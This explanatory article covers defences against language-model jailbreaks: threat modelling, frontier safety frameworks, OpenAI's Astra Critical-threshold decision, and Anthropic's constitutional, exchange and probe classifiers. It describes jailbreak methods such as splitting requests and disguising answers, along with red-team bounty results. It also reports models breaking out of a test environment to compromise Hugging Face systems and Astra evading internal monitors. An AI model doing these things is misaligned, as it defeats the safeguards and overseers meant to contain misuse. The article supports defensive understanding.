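# How threat modelling and runtime filtering work together to defend language models against jailbreaks

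## What are jailbreaks, threat models and runtime filters?

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chat assistants and coding agents, train them to decline some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do something its safeguards should prevent. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, uses the term only for technical interventions, but developers also rely on measures such as closing accounts and limiting who gets access.

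Much of the defence against jailbreaks comes from two methods, threat modelling and runtime filtering. In threat modelling, the developer writes down before release what could be harmed, who could harm it, how, and with what resources, then chooses safeguards accordingly. In runtime filtering, software inspects users' prompts, the model's responses or both while the model is in use, and blocks those that look harmful.

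### From account to response

Most people use the strongest models through a hosted service. The developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on machines it controls, and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can place checks between the user and the model. If the weights are downloadable, anyone can run the model on their own computer without those checks. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, they can also delete code meant to prevent harmful uses or undo the safety training.

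Suppose a programmer runs a small online shop, and a scanning tool finds a known flaw in its login page. The programmer pastes the code into a chat window and asks for a fix.

The request arrives under an account, so the developer already knows something about the sender. It may have checked the customer's identity at sign-up, and it can block an account with a record of abuse. An input filter can then check the prompt and stop it. If the prompt reaches the model, the model may still decline it because of refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers reward answers that human raters approve of, and they also write their own attacks and train the model to handle them. That second technique, adversarial training, needs specific examples of failure, which is why the *International AI Safety Report* compares it to a game of cat and mouse. As the model writes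 its response piece by piece, an output filter can check the text and cut it off partway. Afterwards, the developer can still search stored conversations for misuse that nothing stopped at the time, which is called offline monitoring.

The programmer asking for the login page should notice none of this, because nothing in the request looks dangerous and the model returns working code. If a filter did block the request, the result would depend on the product. When Anthropic brought its model Claude Fable 5 back into service in July 2026, it had blocked requests sent to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user notified (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

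Refusal training changes the model's weights, whereas a filter is usually a separate system that runs alongside the model. The two are easy to confuse because the user gets no answer in either case. After a researcher posted what looked like a jailbreak of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model past its conversational refusals, and that the independent filters guarding against the most serious risks would have kept running. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that interpretation, but it is still true that a harmful answer can get out of such a system only if the model complies and every filter on the path misses it.

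### Why a universal jailbreak is worse than a slip

Jailbreaks differ widely in what they give an attacker. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour. For example, a certain wording might make a model demonstrate an attack on one old software flaw but fail on every other request. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's attacks on leading models, Xander Davies contrasts a one-off toxic remark with a method that repeatedly yields harmful and accurate information.

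Studies differ on the exact bar. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a family of filters built at Anthropic, sets a high one. The technique must reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and get detailed, specific answers. A technique that meets this bar in effect leaves the model with no safeguards.

They worry about universal jailbreaks more than single failures because of the attacker they have in mind, a non-expert who wants to carry out a complicated scientific process. This attacker can't check whether an answer is right, and so needs a method that works reliably. The process has many steps, and help with only a few is of little use. General knowledge isn't enough either, because the attacker needs instructions as detailed as the work requires. A universal jailbreak supplies reliable, detailed help throughout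 the process.

The more steps a harmful project has, the more a jailbreak's reliability matters. Suppose a project needs correct help with ten steps, and a jailbreak succeeds or fails independently on each. A technique that works half the time gets through all ten about once in a thousand attempts (0.5 to the tenth power), while one that works 95% of the time does so in about 60% of attempts. Attackers can narrow this gap by retrying failed steps, but only if they recognise the failures, which novices often can't do.

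Universality is a good guide to a jailbreak's danger in domains like biological weapons, where an attacker must complete many steps, but a rougher guide for software flaws, where one answer can do the damage. In a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic counts breadth as one of four factors, and a technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero for it. But graders can still raise the overall rating when a single output is bad enough, for example a previously unknown critical flaw in software that much of the world runs.

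### Threat modelling

Security engineers used threat modelling to anticipate problems long before language models existed. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines it as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. A representation can be as simple as a whiteboard sketch of where data enters, where it goes and who can access it.

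The best-known version of threat modelling consists of four questions, which the security consultant Adam Shostack refined between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he explains the wording of each question and objects to paraphrasing them.

The first question is "What are we working on?" People often change this to "What are we building?", which Shostack thinks does harm because it leads teams to analyse an entire product, including finished parts that are expensive to change and unlikely to be changed. The second question, "What can go wrong?", is deliberately free of jargon so that executives and engineers can both answer it. The third, "What are we going to do about it?", allows for more than repairs, since a team can reduce a risk, remove it, transfer it or accept it. The last, "Did we do a good job?", covers both the effectiveness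 and the efficiency of the work. The Manifesto, which Shostack co-wrote, uses "a good enough job" instead. He sees the appeal for beginners but worries that the softer wording draws attention away from the long term.

These questions apply, for example, to a company about to release a hosted coding assistant that is very good at finding software flaws. Someone could use the assistant to find a flaw that no other tool would have found, then have it write an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. The company could block all talk of vulnerabilities, but then a shop owner with a broken login page would get no help either. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead sorted cybersecurity work into four categories. Repairing a flaw that someone has already identified counts as benign. Finding flaws that other available models could also find counts as low-risk "dual use", meaning it serves attackers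 and defenders alike. Writing exploits, or finding flaws that other models can't, counts as high-risk dual use, which Anthropic intended its filters to block. Prohibited use covers things like ransomware, which offer far more to attackers than to defenders. The company can learn whether it did a good job only by having people attack the result.

Threat modelling for ordinary software is mostly about protecting the system and its data from outsiders. In AI misuse, the attacker is a customer, the system may be working perfectly, and the victim is a third party, perhaps a hospital with no connection to the model.

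Threat modelling entered AI developers' governance documents through their policies on dangerous capabilities, now usually called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed commitments to publish their own. Many frameworks now include threat modelling, and the *International AI Safety Report* gives Meta's exercises to anticipate misuse as one example. OpenAI uses threat models in its release decisions. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company uses them to judge how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place, and it commits to holding back a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are small enough.

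These documents change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI (2026) published a companion framework in May showing how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. By August it was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

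### A classifier and a threshold

Most runtime filters are built from classifiers. A classifier is a trained model, typically smaller than the one it guards, that reads some text (or the guarded model's internal activity) and returns a score for how likely the material is to be harmful. Someone chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks whatever scores above it. In the system that Sharma and colleagues built, the output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of one), and the response stops as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

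A filter of this kind can err by flagging or blocking a harmless exchange (a false positive) or by letting a harmful one through (a false negative). Suppose a classifier gives five requests the following scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Request | Actual purpose | Score | Threshold at 0.8 | Threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the known flaw in a login page | Harmless | 0.10 | Allows | Allows |
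| Explain a famous flaw from ten years ago | Harmless | 0.30 | Allows | Allows |
| Search a program for flaws, to attack its users | Harmful | 0.60 | Allows (false negative) | Blocks |
| Search a program for flaws, to fix them | Harmless | 0.65 | Allows | Blocks (false positive) |
| Write a working exploit for a stranger's website | Harmful | 0.95 | Blocks | Blocks |

With a threshold of 0.8, the filter blocks no honest users but misses one attacker. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches the attacker but blocks an honest user. No threshold sorts all five requests correctly, because the two in the middle look nearly the same and the harmless one scores higher. A threshold of 0.62 would be worse than either, because the filter would make both mistakes. Only a better classifier or information from outside the text can separate those two requests.

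The trade-off is harsher in practice because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If the ratio is ten thousand to one, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests will block a hundred of them for every harmful request it receives.

Developers sometimes choose to block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the "safety margin" and blocks them so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that users would find this frustrating. The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that only unlocks requests within it gives the user something that was probably harmless anyway. Developers can narrow the margin too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update after which the biology filter triggered on many fewer benign requests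 than at launch.

### Who decides and who enforces

The right threshold for a classifier depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Judging that is part of threat modelling, because it can't be determined from the classifier itself.

Standard decision theory makes the link exact. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the loss from letting a harmful request through and *F* the loss from blocking a harmless one. Allowing the request has an expected loss of *pM*, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*. Blocking therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

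In practice, a classifier's score is not always a trustworthy probability. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that frontier safety frameworks typically avoid explicit numerical risk thresholds. *M* therefore tends to be a matter of judgement. The formula still explains why a company might run a strict filter for biological weapons and a relaxed one for a lesser harm.

Developers use the threat model to decide what to defend and how strongly, and the runtime filter enforces part of that decision on each exchange. It can't enforce all of it because some relevant facts never appear in the text. A security tester with a signed contract and an attacker may type the same sentence. Anthropic says legitimate and malicious uses of high-risk dual-use work differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. It planned to keep blocking such work on Fable 5 until it had better ways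 to limit access to people it could trust. Meanwhile, it offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners for defensive work.

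## How is a threat model for misuse built, and what does it decide?

A threat model for misuse ends in a safeguard requirement, which specifies whom the developer must stop and what it must stop them from doing. To build the threat model, the developer chooses a domain of harm, narrows it to particular routes to that harm, and describes the person who might take them. The developer then works out what that person could do without the language model, tests how much more they could do with the model when it has no safeguards, and decides how much risk to tolerate.

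### Choosing a harm and a route to it

A company can't test for every conceivable harm, so it needs a rule for choosing. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible path to causing harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, meaning that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be new, meaning that the same actor couldn't cause it at the same scale or cost without frontier AI. Finally, it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy. Three domains meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research.

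A domain that fails gets no capability threshold to trigger safeguards automatically. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons in a lesser "research" category, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. In April 2025 it also dropped persuasion, arguing that the risk doesn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. thezvi accepts that persuasion also needs a response from society, but points out that OpenAI's first framework had a Critical threshold for a model persuasive enough to move almost anyone to action.

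A whole domain is still too broad to defend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who narrows a domain such as cyber offence to a specific pathway, such as writing a computer virus. The developer uses tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to guide this choice, since a pathway the model can't help with needs little protection. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the process into five stages, from the first idea to release, and tests how much its models help with each.

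Narrowing a threat model can leave some risks out. Clymer and colleagues build a safety case, a structured argument that risk is below a stated level. One of its main claims is that the assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along the chosen pathway. If a second route exists, the rest of the argument doesn't cover it.

### Describing the actor

"Terrorist" and "hacker" are too vague to test against. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. They count an effort as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by the chosen route.

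Skill determines which questions the person has to ask and whether they would notice a wrong answer. Money limits how many accounts, jailbreaks and supplies they can buy. The time limit excludes people whose interest lasts only an afternoon, and it matters for safeguards because the person may not be willing to spend the hours needed to get past a filter.

These definitions vary between developers. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a "basic relevant technical background", which would include a recent biology graduate. Clymer and colleagues probably wouldn't count that graduate as a novice. The difference could change a verdict, because the graduate might use a model's advice to fix a failed laboratory procedure that a complete beginner couldn't start.

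### Measuring what the model adds

A threat model for misuse focuses on uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a language model gives someone beyond the tools they already have. Measuring uplift requires a baseline. For theirs, Clymer and colleagues imagine that the developer never releases the assistant, then estimate how long a novice would take to cause the harm and how many novices would spend that long trying.

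For biological and chemical weapons, the baseline against which OpenAI compares its models is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A fixed date helps because, if a company compared each model only with the previous one, small improvements could add up to a large one without any model crossing the threshold.

OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

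Developers next test the model without its safeguards. Suppose a team gives forty novices a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. Two succeed with 2021 tools, and fourteen succeed with a version of the model that never refuses, an uplift of 30 percentage points. Perhaps three succeed with the ordinary version, which declines most of their questions. A developer who tested only the ordinary version would learn about its refusals but not how much help a jailbroken model could give.

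For this reason Clymer and colleagues start from an assistant trained to answer everything. OpenAI likewise tests a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. Automated tests come first, with pass marks set in advance. Slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts, then check whether the scores are a reliable measure of those abilities.

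### Setting the tolerable risk and writing the requirement

Clymer and colleagues have the developer set a number, *T*, for the greatest expected harm it will accept, measured in a unit such as deaths per year or financial damage. They then use a quantitative uplift model to compare the system's expected harm with *T*. Few companies work this way in public. OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and relies on people to judge when they do.

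The developer can now write the requirement. For each plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI specifies which safeguards address it, how to measure their effectiveness and how effective they must be. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, a requirement might be that a person with no relevant experience and less than $30,000 would need so long to extract help with this pathway that the assistant adds less than *T* to expected harm. Engineers can test this because, unlike "the model must not help with weapons", it specifies whom a red team (people or systems authorised to attack the safeguards) should imitate, which requests they should try and what they should measure.

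### When the actor is an expert team

Some safeguards in this argument would no longer be enough if the attacker were a well-funded team of experts instead of a novice. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. A team with $3 million could outbid most novices for a jailbreak, or find its own and keep it secret. Identity checks and account bans are a serious obstacle to one person with one identity, but less so to an organisation that can recruit people or use stolen documents.

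Clymer and colleagues require red teamers to be more competent, on average, than the attackers they stand in for. A developer can easily hire people who are better than novices, but hiring people who are better than a government's weapons scientists or best hackers is much harder. A failed attack by the red team is therefore also weaker evidence of what a government's team could do.

Experts also need less from the model. They can spot wrong answers and do most steps themselves, so a narrow jailbreak that supplies one missing piece may be enough. To defend against them, a developer has to depend more on measures that still work when attackers persist, such as offering the capability only to vetted users, protecting the weights from theft, or withholding the model.

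OpenAI has two thresholds in each domain, and in biology the actor is much of the difference between them.

| Domain | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new attacks from a high-level goal |
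| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

For the first two domains, a model at the High threshold needs strong safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any domain, OpenAI's rule requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

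The Critical threshold for cybersecurity does not specify an actor. If a model can plan and carry out an attack when given a goal, a novice with unrestricted access becomes about as dangerous as an expert team. The developer can then no longer rely on most users lacking the skill to do much with what the model gives them.

### How companies turn thresholds into commitments

Frontier safety frameworks attach consequences to these thresholds. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The features the policies share include conditions for halting development and a commitment to tests that don't underestimate a model's capabilities.

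At OpenAI, staff compile the results of a model's tests in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reads it and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the safeguards against each route to severe harm, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

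In September 2026, OpenAI still based its decisions on version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. The companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, has a much lower bar for serious risk. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would meet that definition but fall far short of severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*.

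The newer document also covers more risks, including loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation. The latter brings back part of the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the top two of the document's three risk tiers closely follow the High and Critical thresholds.

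Other developers have their own versions. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its Critical Capability Levels so that the strictest governance applies to the most critical threats, though it also applies some mitigations before a model reaches a level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. Anthropic's policy already had counterparts to OpenAI's two reports, as OpenAI acknowledges. Clymer and colleagues describe how Anthropic, applying its policy in 2025, first warned that its next model might well need stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and later activated them for a release.

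### The Astra decision

OpenAI first placed a model, Astra, at the Critical threshold in September 2026. Based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company had announced on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that failed to meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic applications for risky actions.

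OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed the finding and gave some of the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. During the test, it also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.

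Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it combined new flaws into an attack that could run commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it found a way to go from ordinary user permissions to full control.

These results are remarkable, but the threshold requires exploits for many hardened critical systems, and the published examples are narrower than that. OpenAI had more evidence than it published, and its rules call for a judgement based on all of it. It also has a policy of caution in doubtful cases, and describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

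OpenAI delayed training and expanded monitoring, though the threshold wasn't the reason for all of this. During internal tests earlier in the summer, other OpenAI models had broken out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on OpenAI's latest models, which the company attributes to that incident. It also describes a longer hold on OpenAI's largest planned run, which restarted on August 28. Because of the Critical finding, OpenAI also extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that this kind of monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

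OpenAI's written rule was to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't contain one, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Instead of halting all development, the company paused some work, continued other work under tighter controls, and set out in *Path to Astra* what the safeguards had to achieve. They must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. This requirement defines the harm precisely but doesn't specify the attacker's budget, skill level or time limit.

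On the same page, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards met the framework's standard for release. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced security tasks such as creating proof-of-concept exploits, and only a small group of testers could initially use the model for such work. OpenAI also accepted more false positives. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

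### What the law requires

Laws now require the largest developers to carry out parts of this process. In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show how they comply by signing a code of practice that includes a chapter on safety and security.

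To meet California's requirements, OpenAI says it publishes a framework describing how it assesses, manages and mitigates catastrophic risks, issues transparency reports on its models, and reports critical safety incidents to the authorities. For the European code, it says it maintains a safety and security framework and publishes a summary. It also writes a report on each covered model and must update that report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. A serious incident could undermine that case, as could further training that changes what the model can do. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

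OpenAI must therefore write down its threat modelling and keep it current. It documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. It reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. But under both regimes, OpenAI sets its own risk tiers and itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

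### Companies judging themselves

Critics object that the company that profits from a release also sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can overrule them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure of the April 2025 revision but argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI never specifies how sure it must be that its safeguards work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

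Astra is some evidence against the most cynical version of the objection. OpenAI gave its flagship model its most restrictive label, although it could easily have used the word "many" in the threshold as an excuse not to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, also describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release.

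Outside assessors can find out whether a company's evidence is sound, but they have a harder time with the other half of the objection, which is about how much risk is acceptable. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions in the first place. That may well have been reasonable, but outsiders can't check the decision against a standard as loose as "sufficiently minimize". If the company published a *T*, even one it chose itself, outsiders could argue that the number was too high or that the evidence didn't support it.

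## How does a runtime filter detect and block a harmful exchange?

A safeguard requirement describes a harm, such as helping a novice through one stage of making a weapon. A runtime filter has to check every conversation against that description, usually before the user sees the next word. Anthropic explained how its filters do this in two detailed papers published a year apart. Attackers found ways around the first design, and Anthropic changed most of it in the second.

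### Written rules and two classifiers

The filters that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025 start from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that is based on a threat model and sorts subjects into harmful and harmless. The version for chemical weapons lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. The list of harmless subjects is meant to keep the filters from treating all chemistry as suspicious.

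A language model then writes most of the training data. The researchers used a "helpful-only" model, trained to be useful but not to refuse, to write questions in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. They multiplied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by applying known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model invent new attacks, and added ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors. If the rules change, the team can edit the constitution, generate new data and retrain.

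The 2025 system had two classifiers, both language models fine-tuned for this task. The input classifier read the prompt and could block it before the model answered. The output classifier read only the response, and after each token it updated a score that predicted whether the complete response would be harmful.

Stopping a response is irreversible, because the user never sees the harmless text that might have followed. The output classifier is therefore trained partly on the highest score it has given so far in a response, which teaches it to raise its score only when it is confident. But the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. To prevent this, training starts with each token's own score and shifts gradually to the highest score so far.

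### The first red-teaming programme

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues ran a bounty programme through HackerOne, a company that organises such tests. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Each participant could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single technique that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. The participants knew how the system was built. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying to break it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

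A language model graded the answers against a list of key facts taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer earned money if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports passed this test on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading, and that their answers were less useful than the scores suggest.

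In one report that initially looked like a universal jailbreak, the classifier had correctly flagged the response, but an error in the surrounding software let the user receive up to 128 more tokens.

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for real use. The better-known figures come from a later version, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku with a new constitution for chemical weapons. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The HackerOne participants never attacked this version, so the 2025 paper doesn't show that a single system was both practical and able to withstand thousands of hours of human attack. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional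 Classifiers*, bug-bounty testing of the first generation eventually produced one universal jailbreak.

### Judging the prompt and response together

Each of the two classifiers saw only one side of the conversation, and attackers exploited this. They could split a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent to the input classifier, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier couldn't interpret it without the prompt.

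Splitting and disguising content also makes the model perform worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two such techniques on Claude Opus 4. The model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one technique and to 49% with the other. A novice who can't check the answers would get little from a model that is wrong more than half the time. The researchers were still concerned, because the difference between the two techniques suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

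They used an exchange classifier, which judges a response together with the prompt that produced it. The classifier first reads the prompt alone, then reads the response in small batches as the model writes it, each time with the prompt as context. The system stores its earlier work on the prompt, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every batch. Seeing both helps because a split request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put the pieces together, and a disguised answer is easier to interpret beside the instructions for disguising it. The team had their existing input classifier read both the prompt and the response, which required no special training.

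The exchange classifier costs about 50% more to run than the two it replaced, because a larger model now reads the responses.

In the new round of red teaming, participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

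These counts are so small that, if the two designs were equally strong, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The two designs also protected different models, although the researchers doubt that this made much difference. The best reason to believe the improvement is real is that the exchange classifier has access to the information that the old attacks depended on hiding.

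### Escalating instead of refusing

The filter uses a cascade of two classifiers to save computing power. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes those it flags to a larger, more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing power but doesn't interrupt the user, so the first classifier can be small and overly sensitive.

The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one. If the large one uses 1 unit per exchange, running the small one on every exchange uses about 0.33 units. The large one runs on about 10% of exchanges, which adds 0.10 units and brings the total to 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the large classifier on every exchange. Together with more efficient software and newer classifiers, the cascade reduced compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used.

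An attack that the small classifier misses never reaches the large one, so the team set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier red teaming.

Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier, and no single technique got the system to answer all eight questions. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks of this system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results are therefore evidence about attackers as skilled and motivated as the participants, who could earn up to $35,000, and a more capable team could do better.

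### Reading the model's own activations

The small classifier accounts for about 77% of the two-stage system's compute (0.33 of 0.43). The next step was to replace it with something that uses much less.

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a filter can read them at almost no extra cost. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that does this. For the token at position *t*, it calculates

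*p*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*)

*p*ₜ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given everything up to that token. ψₜ is the list of activations at that position, and *W* is a list of weights, one for each activation, learned in training. To compute *W*ᵀψₜ, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. *b* is a learned constant that shifts the total up or down. The shifted total is the logit *z*ₜ, which can be any number. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and a logit of 3 about 95%.

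Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each to illustrate how much computation filtering takes. A probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The score for a single token is unreliable, because one odd word can produce a high logit in a harmless answer. In training, the probe therefore uses the average over a window of *M* tokens:

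z̄ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁)/*M*

Suppose *M* is 16 and one token has a logit of 8, while the 15 before it each have a logit of −4. On its own, the last token would give a probability above 99.9%, and the filter would stop the response. The average of all 16 logits is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 4%. If all 16 tokens had a logit of 3, the average would be 3 and the probability 95%. Averaging removes isolated spikes but keeps sustained evidence of harm. In the team's tests, a window of about 16 tokens worked best. Shorter windows removed too little noise, and much longer ones also made the probe worse. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that it has to store only one number.

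A second change deals with the labels. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. If a harmful and a harmless exchange share the same opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that opening. The team instead weights each position's error in proportion to e^(z̄ₜ/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Positions with low scores then count for very little, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with little penalty. A confident false alarm counts heavily, which is appropriate because a single flag ends the response.

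Anthropic's 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reported that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. The improved probe of 2026 outperformed the cascade's small classifier and nearly matched the large one on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, but it also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

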